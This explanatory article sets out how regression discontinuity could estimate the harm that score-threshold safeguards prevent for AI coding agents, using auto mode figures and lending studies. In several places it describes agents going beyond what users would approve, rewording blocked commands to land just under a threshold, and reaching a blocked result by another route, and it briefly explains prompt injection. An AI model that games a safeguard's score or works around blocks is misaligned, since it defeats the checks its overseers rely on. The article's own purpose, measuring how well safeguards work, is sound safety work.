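# Regression discontinuity at the blocking threshold of AI agent safeguards

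## What is compared at a safeguard's blocking threshold, and why?

Regression discontinuity is a statistical method for estimating the effect of a decision that depends on whether a score passes a cutoff. For example, a lender might approve every applicant above a certain credit score. The method compares cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it, because the two groups should differ little except in the decision itself.

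Some AI agents now work under a rule of the same form. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as running a shell command, deleting a file or sending a payment. The agent proposes each action before it runs, and a separate system, called a safeguard, checks the action and either allows or blocks it. Some safeguards give each action a score, S, where a higher number means more risk, and block the action when the score reaches a threshold, c. Whoever sets that threshold would like to know how much harm the blocking prevents, but this is hard to measure because a blocked action never runs.

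Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, typed "cancel my job". The agent queried a computing cluster, picked the job whose name matched most closely, and tried to delete it. On a shared cluster, that job could belong to someone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard scores actions from 0 to 1, blocks at 0.70, and gives this deletion a 0.72. The block may have saved a week of computation if the job was a colleague's, or just made the user retry if it was their own. The log would show the same blocked deletion with a score of 0.72 in both cases.

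For some blocked actions, a reviewer can get quite far by looking up who owned the job, but they still have to judge what would have happened. The deletion might have failed for lack of permissions, or the owner might already have finished with the job.

### Blocks and harms

Statisticians handle this with potential outcomes. Every action has two, one if it runs and one if the safeguard blocks it, and only one ever occurs. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) shows this as a table with a row for each case, a column for each outcome, and a question mark wherever the outcome did not occur. Causal inference then amounts to filling in the question marks. In a safeguard's log, the column for "harm if it runs" has an entry for every action scored below the threshold, provided somebody checks whether harm occurred, and a question mark for every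 action at or above the threshold.

This is the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates it with bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces the problem to the source of the data, because the decision system one hopes to improve also produced the records used to judge the improvement. Ignoring the missing outcomes can lead to badly wrong results. In a small example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), every accepted case has the same outcome. Nothing in the accepted data then counts against a more extreme model, so fitting to those data alone pushes the model's parameter to the largest value allowed.

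*Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) uses the fact that the outcome of a rejected trade can be partly observed. The market carries on after an automated system rejects a trade, so one can look up what the price did. No comparable record shows whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid, or what a blocked deletion would have done.

The number of blocks can be a misleading measure of what a safeguard prevents. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a safeguard made of formal rules, with no score, on five small language models doing customer service tasks. The safeguard stopped 1,702 tool calls over two runs of the tasks, an average of 851 per run. In a single run without the safeguard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbade and that changed something. Per run, that is about 26 blocks for each forbidden change.

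The two counts differ slightly in scope, since the 33 excludes calls that changed nothing. Of the stopped calls, 551 were invalid anyway, nearly all of them from agents in the telecom tasks trying to use tools on the customer's own device. Another 164 broke no rules except two that were stricter than the benchmark's own policy. The total also includes each repeat of a blocked call.

The gap was smaller in a simulated bank. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) set a limit of $1,000 per transfer and gave agents the same requests under two regimes, one that blocked forbidden transfers and one that recorded them but let them through. On requests that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1, now an old model, attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases under the blocking regime and completed one in 41% under the permissive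 regime. Counting every block as a prevented violation would therefore have overstated the number prevented by a factor of two.

In testing, researchers can run the task again without the safeguard to see what would have happened. Three reviewers made this kind of comparison for *AgentGuard* (2026), classifying 300 executions of 100 coding tasks. They credited the safeguard with a safety gain only when it prevented an abnormal action that occurred in the baseline, and they found that 55 executions lost some harmless work because of the safeguard. A live deployment has no baseline run, and operators would not allow a harmful action, such as deleting a colleague's job, just to observe the result. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) also stresses that a block changes what the agent does next. The direct harm prevented (the harm the blocked action itself would have done) can therefore exceed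 the net harm prevented if the agent reaches the same result by another route.

### What developers measure instead: auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is a widely used safeguard, and Anthropic has published a good deal about its performance. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. In an October 22 update, Anthropic announced that it would also be the default in most Claude apps on those plans from the following week. Before auto mode became the default, Claude Code by default asked users to approve commands one at a time, and they approved 97% of the requests.

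Auto mode allows some actions without sending them to a classifier, including reading files and editing files inside the project folder. The rest, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which is a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the output of tools, because an attacker might have planted instructions there. The classifier works in two stages. The first is instructed to err towards blocking and answers yes or no in one token. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same input before deciding. The agent receives any denial with the reason for it.

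Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Size | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more overeager actions through. The 17% figure is the closest to real use but also the least certain, because it is based on about nine actions out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

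These rates depend on how someone labelled each action. The 52 came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or where it was flagged afterwards, so "dangerous" records a judgement, and mostly not an observed loss. The share of blocked actions that were dangerous also depends on how common dangerous actions are, which the error rates don't measure. With error rates of 0.4% and 17%, about one block in six stops something dangerous if one action in a thousand is dangerous, rising to about two in three if one in a hundred is.

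Anthropic's other evidence has related limits. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company swapped a clearly dangerous command into one approval request. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The difference is large, but the study's designers already knew these commands were dangerous, and a threshold matters most in doubtful cases.

Anthropic came closer to measuring actual outcomes when it graded real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode was not yet the default, so users or their employers had chosen it, and people who choose different modes may well give their agents different work. The comparison is also between the whole safeguard and manual approval,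 so it does not show what the most borderline blocks achieve.

The company also mentions that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll firm, have included a denial since mid-May, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". That may be true, but the figure would be the same if every denied action had been harmless.

### Safeguards with a numeric threshold

To compare borderline actions one has to know which actions were borderline, and for auto mode outsiders cannot. Anthropic describes its decisions as allow or block and publishes no numeric threshold. (A one-token answer from a language model does rest on a probability, so the company could perhaps recover a score for the first stage.)

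Other safeguards do expose a number. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents a check that developers can build into their own agents. Prompt injection is an attack that hijacks an agent through instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page. Before a tool call runs, a language model returns its confidence, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the call does not fit what the user asked for. The check trips if that confidence reaches a threshold the developer sets, which is 0.7 in the sample configuration. In the documentation's example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the check trips because the agent proposes to wire $1,000 to an unknown recipient as well as look up the weather.

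The output for each call includes both the confidence score and the threshold, so a developer who keeps these records can see how close each action came to the threshold. They would still have to find out separately whether the allowed actions did harm. The score measures how poorly an action fits the request, not how much damage it would do, so a ruinous deletion that the user plainly asked for could still get a low score.

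Scores and thresholds vary between safeguards. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* describes a judge that scores each tool call from 0 to 100 and blocks those below a pass mark, by default between 70 and 75. A higher score means a safer action, so the scale has to be reversed to match the usage here. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that blocks an action when its score for immediate hazard reaches a threshold calibrated on safe runs. The system also puts an action on hold when a second, combined score crosses a separate threshold. An action just under the blocking threshold may therefore still not run, and a comparison of the two sides would have to account for this.

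### The comparison at the cutoff

Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced regression discontinuity in 1960 for situations where researchers cannot assign a treatment at random. According to *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, a review by Cattaneo and Titiunik (2022), the design needs a score for every case, a known cutoff, and a rule that treats cases differently on either side of it. One study in the review concerns Head Start, an American social programme. In 1965 the government helped the 300 poorest counties apply for Head Start money. Ludwig and Miller compared child mortality in counties barely poor enough to get this help with mortality in counties that just missed it.

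Safeguards resemble lending, where only one side of the threshold has an outcome. A lender might approve everyone with a credit score of 620 or more. An applicant with a score of 618 is probably much like one with 622, but only the second gets a loan and can default on it. The default rate just above 620 is therefore a reasonable guess at what the rate just below would have been if those applicants had received loans.

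A safeguard reverses the direction, because actions with low scores go ahead. In the invented example, where the threshold is 0.70, 500 actions scored between 0.68 and 0.70. All of them ran, and a later review found that 30 of them, or 6%, did harm. The deletion on the cluster scored 0.72 and never ran. If actions just above the threshold are like those just below it, about 6% of them would also have done harm, and blocking them prevents that direct harm. The marginal harm rate is the rate for actions exactly at the threshold. The 6% is an average over a narrow band, but in practice analysts usually fit models instead. As Hardt and Recht explain, they fit one model to the cases below the threshold and another to those above, then take the difference between the two predictions at the threshold. For direct harm, only the lower side needs a model, because blocked actions do no direct harm.

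Comparing actions on either side of the threshold exposes nobody to additional risk, because the just-allowed actions have already run. A developer could learn the same thing, and more, by letting a random sample of blocked actions run, but some of those would do harm, such as deleting the colleague's job. The comparison assumes that the harm actions would do if allowed does not jump at the threshold, and its result applies only to actions scored near the threshold. Actions scored 0.97 may be of a different kind. Cattaneo and Titiunik regard precise manipulation of the score as the most important threat to any such design, and an agent that can reword a command and try again might be capable of it.

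No published study appears to have applied regression discontinuity to an agent safeguard. Evidence on how well the method works comes from older uses of automated scores, mainly in lending and content moderation.

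## What does the comparison measure when blocked actions have no outcome?

Researchers can use records from near a threshold to estimate either the direct harm prevented or the net harm prevented, which also reflects what the agent and the user do after the block. The two estimates need different data and assumptions.

### Harm done by the action itself

For each action, let Y(0) be the direct harm if the safeguard allows it and Y(1) the direct harm if the safeguard blocks it, with 1 for harm and 0 for none. (Y could also be a loss in dollars, and the shares below would then become average losses.) Y(1) is always 0, because an action that never runs does nothing. The harm if allowed, for actions with score s, is the average of Y(0) among them:

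m(s) = E[Y(0) | S = s]

"Allowed" here means that the safeguard lets the action through while the rest of the system stays the same, so a deletion that would have failed for lack of permissions counts as harmless.

Bail decisions share this feature, since a detained defendant cannot commit pretrial misconduct. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025) show in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* that when one of the two potential outcomes is known in advance, the much-debated assumption that all judges rank defendants' risk in the same order adds no information about what a new release policy would do.

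At a threshold, knowing Y(1) leaves only m(s) to estimate, and the log shows m(s) for every score below c. The marginal harm rate is therefore

m(c) = the limit of E[Y | S = s] as s approaches c from below,

where Y is the direct harm that reviewers recorded. Since a block brings that harm to zero, m(c) is also the direct harm prevented per action blocked at the threshold.

On a graph of recorded direct harm against score, harm drops to zero at the threshold c however poor the safeguard is. Even if the scores were random, harm would stay level up to c and then fall to zero. The drop is therefore no evidence that the safeguard identifies dangerous actions. All the information is in the height of the curve just below c. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) represents a recorded label as the true label multiplied by an indicator that is 1 if the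 case was selected and 0 if not. In a safeguard's log, this means every blocked action is recorded as zero harm, including those that would have been disastrous. A new classifier trained on those zeros as if they were observed outcomes would learn that the highest-scoring actions are the safest.

### Why just-allowed actions can stand in for just-blocked ones

The limit from below describes actions that ran. It applies to just-blocked actions only if m(s) does not jump at c, which is the continuity assumption. Lee and Lemieux (2009) explain in *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics* why the method needs this assumption. Other methods compare treated and untreated cases with the same characteristics, but a strict threshold rule leaves no score at which some actions run and others don't. The analyst has to compare actions with slightly different scores and assume that the difference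 hardly matters. Lee and Lemieux add in a footnote that the curve for untreated cases, which for a safeguard is m(s), can be enough on its own if it is continuous at the cutoff.

Whether m(s) is continuous depends on how the scores of harmful and harmless actions are distributed. Let p be the share of all proposed actions that would do harm if they ran, h(s) the density of scores among those actions, and g(s) the density among the rest. By Bayes' rule,

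m(s) = p·h(s) / [p·h(s) + (1 − p)·g(s)].

If neither h nor g jumps at c, and some actions score there, then m cannot jump either. Lee and Lemieux use a more general form of this argument, in which people can influence their scores but not control them precisely. Chance then decides which side of the cutoff a borderline case lands on.

This assumption seems a reasonable starting point for a safeguard whose score comes from a language model. A slightly different wording of the same shell command might move the score from 0.79 to 0.81, and there is usually no reason for harmful actions to collect on one side of 0.80, unless an agent has learned to steer its commands to 0.79 (the problem of manipulation). But nobody can test continuity directly, so the Clearinghouse for Labor Evaluation and Research, which grades evidence for the US Department of Labor, accepts only indirect checks in its 2024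 guidelines on regression discontinuity.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard blocks at 0.80. Over a few months, 4,000 actions scored between 0.78 and 0.80. All of them ran, and reviewers found that 80 (2%) did harm. Another 4,000 actions scored between 0.80 and 0.82, and the safeguard blocked them all. If the rate of harm when actions are allowed is about the same throughout this narrow range, m(0.80) is about 2%, and the 4,000 blocks prevented about 80 harmful actions.

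The flat rate is a simplification, and a stronger assumption than continuity. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2024) describes a similar approach, local randomization, which treats cases in a small window as if chance had assigned them to one side or the other. If the score predicts harm well, harm should rise with it even over a short distance. A steady rise from 1.8% at a score of 0.78 to 2.2% at 0.80 would also average 2% among the allowed actions. The marginal harm rate would then be 2.2%, and if the rise continued, the blocked actions would average 2.4%, or 96 harmful actions instead of 80. Fitting a line to the allowed actions corrects most of this error, but the example keeps the flat rate to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

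### Harm in the rest of the session

The 80 prevented actions are a gain only if the harm does not happen another way, such as the user running the command by hand. Checking this requires an outcome that can be measured whether or not the safeguard blocks the action. Studies of judges also use such outcomes, such as later employment, which can be measured even for defendants who were detained. For an agent, the outcome could be whether any harm occurred by the end of the session or whether the agent finished its task.

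Let W be 1 if any harm occurs in the session from the scored action onwards, with W(0) and W(1) for the two potential outcomes. The effect of a block at the threshold is the standard discontinuity estimate:

E[W(1) − W(0) | S = c] = limit of E[W | S = s] from above − limit of E[W | S = s] from below

A negative jump means that the block reduces harm, and the size of the jump is the net harm prevented. W(1) is no longer zero by construction, so outcomes on both sides of the threshold are now informative, and both curves have to be continuous there. The analyst also has to follow sessions after a block, whereas for direct harm they could ignore everything that happened above 0.80.

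In the example, suppose that each of the 8,000 actions belongs to a different session, and that reviewers checked every session for harm:

| | Just allowed (0.78 to 0.80) | Just blocked (0.80 to 0.82) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Harm from the scored action itself | 80 (2.0%) | 0 |
| Other harm in the session | 24 (0.6%) | 56 (1.4%) |
| Any harm in the session | 104 (2.6%) | 56 (1.4%) |

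The blocks prevented 2 percentage points of direct harm, but session harm fells by only 1.2 points, from 2.6% to 1.4%. The difference of 0.8 points is harm that occurred by other routes. In numbers of sessions, the blocks stopped 80 harmful actions and were followed by 32 harms that would not otherwise have occurred, a net reduction of 48. Counting only direct harm would overstate the benefit by two thirds.

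"Other routes" is a loose label for those 32. Some may be cases where the agent found another way to do the same thing, and others may be new problems that the block caused, such as a half-finished database migration. The comparison gives only their total. That total could also be negative, which would make the net harm prevented larger than the direct harm prevented. This could happen if a block prompts the user to check what the agent is doing and stop it before it does something worse.

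The subtraction also depends on how one counts harm. The table assumes that no session contains two separate harms. If 10 of the 80 sessions with a harmful action would have had a second, separate harm later anyway, blocking the action would still leave those 10 sessions harmed. They would then be included in the 0.8 points even though none of the blocked harm had occurred by another route. This problem arises when each session is marked as harmed or unharmed, and counting incidents or adding up losses avoids it.

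The result also depends on how long the study follows users, since a session log would miss the harm if a user runs the blocked command the next morning. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) compared Facebook comments on either side of a classifier's thresholds and followed users for between 7 and 28 days after the comment. What happens just below the threshold matters too. Facebook had a lower threshold for hiding comments and a higher one for deleting them, so the estimate at the higher threshold compares deletion with hiding, not with leaving the comment up. Similarly, if a safeguard allows actions at 0.79 only after showing the user a warning, the comparison measures what a block adds to a warning.

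### What moving the threshold slightly would do

Whoever sets the threshold can also use the jump to estimate the effect of moving it slightly. *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (Ghosh and Wager, 2025) shows that the jump equals the change in the average outcome from a small move of the threshold, divided by the change in the share of cases treated. In the example, lowering the threshold just enough to block 100 more actions would stop about 2 harmful actions but reduce the number of harmed sessions by only about 1.2. The equality holds if moving the threshold does not change the scores or potential outcomes.

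Agent sessions can violate that condition, because a block can change the actions that come after it and their scores. Ghosh and Wager discuss a medical case with the same structure. In Japan, a patient whose fasting blood sugar reaches 110 mg/dL at a yearly check-up receives a pre-diabetes diagnosis and lifestyle advice. If the advice works, the patient is less likely to cross the threshold the following year. Ghosh and Wager add up outcomes and treatments over the whole period, then divide the change in total outcomes by the change in total treatments. Suppose each block at 0.80 led to an average of 0.2 more blocks later in the session, as the agent tried alternatives. The 1.2 points of net harm prevented would then be the effect of 1.2 blocks, or one point per block.

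The comparison does not measure how people change their behavior because they know a threshold exists. Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026), in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, separate this response from the effect of receiving the award in a scholarship experiment in Malawi. Receiving the award had a positive estimated effect on later test scores, but the response to the demanding cutoff was negative and more than twice as large. A user who stops reading commands because they expect the safeguard to catch the bad ones does so on both sides of 0.80, so the comparison cannot detect it.

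### When something else changes at the threshold

Continuity can fail even without a clever agent. Engineers tend to reuse round numbers, so a second rule may well fire at the same score. Suppose the system also makes a backup whenever an action scores 0.80 or more. If the blocked actions ran, the backups would limit the damage, and only 0.5% would do lasting harm, compared with 2% of actions just below the threshold. The log would look the same as before, with recorded harm falling from 2% to zero.

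*Correcting invalid regression discontinuity designs with multiple time period data* (Leventer and Nevo, 2024) works out the resulting error. The observed jump equals the effect on the treated cases plus any jump in what would have happened to them without treatment. Here that is −2.0 = −0.5 + (−1.5). The block itself prevents 0.5 points of harm, and the backup would have prevented the other 1.5 without the block. The 2-point figure is still right for the two rules together, so an operator considering switching both off can use it. But it would badly mislead an operator who wants to keep the backups and drop the blocks.

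Older data can sometimes separate the effect of blocking from the effect of the backups. If the system once made backups at 0.80 but did not yet block anything, the jump in harm during that period is the effect of the backups alone, and one can subtract it from the later jump. This works only if the effect of the older rule stays constant over time (*Difference-in-Discontinuities*, 2024), an assumption that can easily be wrong. Leventer and Nevo re-examined Italian fiscal rules that applied to towns above 5,000 residents, where other regulations changed at the same population. They rejected a constant difference, and allowing for a linear trend made the estimated effects larger. For agents, a new model released between the two periods could change the effect of the backups. The Labor Department's clearinghouse is stricter and does not accept a study as a regression discontinuity if the cutoff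 also assigns cases to another programme.

A human review that starts at the threshold biases the comparison in a different way. Suppose staff review every session in which the safeguard blocked something and find all the harm there, but nobody systematically reviews the other sessions, and half of their harm goes unnoticed. True session harm is still 2.6% just below the threshold and 1.4% just above it, but recorded harm is 1.3% and 1.4%. The safeguard would appear to have no effect or to increase harm very slightly. The estimate of direct harm would also fall from 2% to 1%. Here m(s) is continuous, but the chance of noticing harm jumps at the threshold. Reviewers can avoid this bias by checking sessions on both sides with the same effort, ideally without seeing whether a block occurred.

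The choice of threshold can also spoil the comparison. MDRC's *Using a Regression Discontinuity Design for Evaluation Studies* warns against setting a cutoff after looking at who received which score, and gives the example of a scholarship committee that places the cutoff to include particular students. A safeguard's operator might naturally, and even sensibly, do something similar by reviewing last month's incidents and setting the threshold just below the worst cluster.

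Some of those clusters will be due to chance. If the true harm rate is 2% everywhere and an operator groups the log into batches of 100 actions with similar scores, about 13% of the batches will contain no harm and about 5% will contain five harms or more. If the operator then sets the threshold between an empty batch and a bad one next to it, that month's data will show a jump at the threshold, and an estimate of the marginal harm rate from the same data will be near zero. Using only actions scored after the operator fixed the threshold removes this error.

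Fresh data do not help if the cluster was real. For example, a clean-up script's deletions might always score exactly 0.80 and do harm one time in ten, and an operator might set the threshold at 0.80 to catch them. If those deletions make up 1,000 of the 4,000 just-blocked actions and the rest do harm at the usual 2%, the blocks prevent 160 harmful actions, or 4% of the just-blocked actions. The estimate from the just-allowed actions would still be 2% every month. The best evidence here is probably the log from before the threshold existed, when actions on both sides of 0.80 ran, excluding the incidents that guided the choice of threshold.

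### Overrides and other filters

So far the threshold alone has determined which actions are blocked, but in practice a user may be able to override a block, and another filter, such as DreamGuard's second score, may stop an action that scored below 0.80. Crossing the threshold then raises the chance of a block but doesn't fully determine it, which makes the design fuzzy. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues faced this at Facebook, where user reports could lead to the removal of comments that scored below the threshold, and other automated systems could leave up comments that scored above it.

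The solution is to divide the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the share of actions blocked.

To see how this works for direct harm, change the example. Of the 4,000 actions just below 0.80, other filters now block 200, or 5%. The remaining 3,800 run and 76 do harm, which is 1.9% of the 4,000. Of the 4,000 just above 0.80, users override the block on 600, or 15%, and 6 of those do harm, which is 0.15% of the 4,000. Recorded direct harm falls by 1.75 points while the share blocked rises by 80 points, from 5% to 85%:

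(1.90% − 0.15%) / (85% − 5%) = 2.19%

This is the harm if allowed among "compliers", the actions that the safeguard blocks if they land just above the threshold and that run if they land just below it. Each group of 4,000 contains about 3,200 compliers, of which about 70 would do harm if allowed. The formula works because recorded harm is zero for every blocked action, so crossing the threshold removes the compliers' harm and changes nothing else.

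The overridden actions scored above 0.80 and ran, but their 1% harm rate probably understates the rate for all blocked actions. Users know things that the score does not reflect, such as whether they own the job that the agent is trying to delete, and they presumably override the blocks that look wrong to them. This selection also explains why the harm rate for compliers, 2.19%, is slightly above the 2% among the just-allowed actions that ran. The just-allowed group still contains the safe actions that users would have released if they had been blocked.

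If session harm fell by 0.96 points at the threshold in this version, the same division gives 0.96 / 0.80 = 1.2 points of net harm prevented per complier. Operators may prefer the undivided number for some decisions. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (2025), a guide for medical researchers, distinguishes the effect of a treatment from the effect of the threshold rule, which is like the effect of being assigned a treatment in a clinical trial, whether or not the patient takes it. Here, 0.96 points is the effect of the threshold when users are free to override it, while 1.2 points is the effect of a block that users don't override.

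The ratio requires more assumptions than the simple version. One is monotonicity, which means that no action runs because it scored higher. Two filters in sequence can violate this. An action at 0.79 might go on to a second filter that blocks it, while the same action at 0.81 goes to the user, who approves it. Cattaneo and Titiunik describe the other main requirement, the exclusion restriction, under which crossing the cutoff must affect the outcome only through the treatment. Their example is people who change their behaviour merely because they learn they were assigned to treatment. Users who override a block have just read a warning, and they may watch the command more closely or make a copy first. Their 600 actions would then do less harm than they would have done at 0.79. The ratio would include that difference in the effect of the blocks and overstate the harm they prevented.

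## What have studies of credit-score cutoffs found?

A refused loan has no outcome, so several studies of credit-score cutoffs measure outcomes that refused applicants also have, such as income some years later or default on other debts. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is session harm.

### Outcomes that refused applicants also have

Delis, Fringuellotti and Ongena (2020), in *Credit, Income, and Income Inequality*, studied how a business loan affects the owner's income. A large European bank gave each applicant a private credit score and lent to those above a cutoff. The sample covers 61,863 applications from 15,628 owners of small firms between 2002 and 2016. Owners who just passed earned about 6% more than those who just failed one and three years later, and about 11% more after five years. The gap narrowed from the sixth year on.

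The bank knew the refused owners' later incomes because the owners applied again. The sample contains only owners who applied more than once, had no other bank and stayed in business throughout the period. They reapplied after 2.9 years on average. The bank approved each of them at least once, so the 11% is the effect of one refusal on people who got a loan on another occasion. An owner whose firm collapsed after a refusal would be missing from the data, which could make refusals look less harmful than they were. Delis and colleagues tested for selection and concluded that it did not bias their result. A study of agents could be biased in the same way if its log left out sessions that users abandoned after a block.

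A new loan can also make borrowers more likely to default on debts they already have. De Giorgi, Drenik and Seira (2017), in *Sequential Banking*, studied credit card applications to one of Mexico's largest banks, which used a cutoff of 670 in some periods and 700 in others. At the cutoff, the approval rate rose by about 45 percentage points from a base of 3%. For applicants near 670, getting the card raised the chance of defaulting on an existing card within 18 months by 18 points, from a base of 20%. Default on other kinds of loan, such as car loans, rose by 20 points from a base of 35%.

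Bank A's records would have shown only the defaults on its own card. De Giorgi and colleagues could also see the losses to other lenders because the credit bureau had records of all the applicants' formal loans.

Near the higher cutoff of 700, by contrast, the estimated effect on card defaults was small and negative, although less precise. Bank A had been lending to people with lower scores to reach those with little access to credit. It pulled back when this lending proved unprofitable, which it could not have predicted from an estimate at 700 alone.

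The published version, *The Extension of Credit with Non-Exclusive Contracts and Sequential Banking Externalities*, dropped most of its 604,509 applications to get a clean comparison, according to its appendix. It excluded people who already banked with Bank A, because the bank approved them much more freely and their approval rate did not jump at the cutoff. It also excluded months in which the bank was trying out several cutoffs close together. This left 106,444 applications, of which the study used those within 30 points of the cutoff.

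They also kept only the last application from each person. This probably does little harm when people seldom reapply, but it would ruin a study of agents. If an agent rewords a blocked command until one version passes, the data would contain only the version that passed.

The lending rule most like a safeguard comes from Paraguay, where Banco Familiar offered a loan of up to $450 to anyone whose probability of default, as predicted by an algorithm, was 0.196 or less. Loan officers had no say in the decision. In *Does Formal Credit Lead to More Financial Inclusion or Distress?*, Azevedo, Lafortune and colleagues (2019) studied records for the 1,060 applicants within 0.004 of the cutoff. About 70% of the eligible applicants took the loan, and none of the ineligible ones got it.

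Two to three years later, the eligible applicants were dealing more with lenders, who made 0.60 more credit-bureau enquiries about them per 100 days than the average of 0.82 for ineligible applicants. The share with unpaid debt was 11 percentage points higher than the 40% among ineligible applicants, but the standard error was 7 points, so the true effect could be anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 25 points. Their credit scores did get significantly worse. The harm seems to have been concentrated among people whom lenders had often enquired about before. The share with unpaid debt rose by 40 points in that group, with no sign of an increase among people with no earlier enquiries.

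Part of the uncertainty comes from rounding. The bank supplied rounded scores, so the 1,060 applicants had only eight distinct scores, four on each side of the cutoff. Rounding also weakened a check for a suspicious surplus of applicants on the eligible side. The estimate implied about twice as many applicants just inside the cutoff as just outside, but it was too imprecise for Azevedo and colleagues to rule out a smooth distribution. The full data had a visible surplus, which the bank attributed to busy staff not entering applicants they had turned away. A safeguard whose model gives its confidence to one decimal place would produce a log with a worse version of the same rounding problem.

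### The marginal borrower

These estimates don't show whether the people a lender barely approved were worth lending to. To judge that, the lender needs to know how often they defaulted or how much profit it made on them, and it can observe these outcomes only for approved loans. The default rate just on the approved side of the cutoff is the lending equivalent of the marginal harm rate.

Economists often test for discrimination by studying marginal borrowers, the applicants a lender only just accepts. This is called the outcome test, and the idea goes back to Gary Becker. If a lender applies the same standard to two groups, the marginal borrowers from each should be equally profitable. If those from one group are more profitable, the lender has been holding that group to a higher standard.

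Average default rates can give the wrong idea of a lender's approval limit. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a default risk of 10% or less. In one town it approves 900 people with a 2% risk and 100 with a 10% risk, and in another it approves 500 of each. Default rates will average 2.8% in the first town and 6% in the second, so someone might conclude that the lender was too lenient in the second, even though the limit was 10% in both. This is known as the infra-marginality problem, because the averages depend heavily on borrowers whose risk was far below the limit.

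Researchers can find marginal borrowers even without a score. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2018) studied a high-cost British lender that assigned new applicants to loan examiners in rotation. Some examiners approved more people than others, and chance decided who got which examiner, so comparing lenient and strict examiners shows how profitable the extra borrowers were. Marginal immigrant applicants brought in £566 more in long-run profit than marginal applicants born in Britain, nearly four times as much. Simple comparisons of average outcomes suggested a much smaller bias against immigrants.

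The gap depended on how the researchers measured success. The lender judged its examiners on short-run default, and by that measure Dobbie and colleagues found no bias against immigrants. The examiners seem to have done what the lender rewarded, at a cost to its long-run profits. Similarly, if an operator tunes a safeguard on the harm that reviewers notice within the session, it might let through too many actions that cause harm later, such as leaking a password.

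The infra-marginality problem also applies to the overall harm rate among an agent's allowed actions. Many of those actions are trivial, like listing the files in a folder, and adding more trivial ones would lower the rate without changing anything near the threshold.

The outcome test could also be useful for safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that just-allowed deletions do harm 1% of the time and just-allowed payments 4% of the time. If the harms are about equally severe, the safeguard is too strict on deletions compared with payments. It could prevent more direct harm with the same number of blocks by using a higher threshold for deletions and a lower one for payments. If a safeguard reveals no score, as with auto mode, the developer could imitate the British study by randomly assigning sessions to a stricter or more lenient version.

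### The dispute over 620

Even a large, precisely measured jump can be hard to interpret. The best-known example involves American mortgages and the FICO credit score, on which higher numbers indicate safer borrowers.

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) examined whether securitization had made lenders careless before the subprime mortgage crisis. Securitization means turning loans into securities and selling them to investors, so the original lender no longer bears the loss if a borrower defaults. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, had advised caution about borrowers with credit scores below 620. Keys and colleagues argued that private investors adopted this as a rule of thumb, which made a loan at 621 easier to sell than a loan at 619. A lender who expects to sell a loan has less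 reason to check things investors never see, such as the borrower's job security.

The data covered more than a million loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little documentation of the borrower's finances, more than twice as many securitized loans had credit scores just above 620 as just below. The borrowers above the cutoff should have been very slightly safer, but their default rate was about 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher. The average default rate was 5% within two years.

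Other evidence seemed to fit this explanation. Lenders have less to find out when a loan has full documentation. The number of these loans doubled at a different cutoff, 600, but their default rate did not change significantly there. Keys and colleagues also expected laws against predatory lending in New Jersey and Georgia to make loans harder to sell. The jump in the number of loans at 620 and the difference in defaults both shrank while the laws were strictly enforced and came back afterwards.

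Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, agreed that defaults jump at 620 but explained the jump differently. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had given their advice directly to lenders. In 1995 Freddie Mac told them to do a basic review of applicants above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. The two companies also built these cutoffs into the software that most lenders used, even for loans that lenders kept or sold to someone else. An applicant at 619 was therefore more likely than one at 620 to face a thorough check by a person, whoever later owned the loan.

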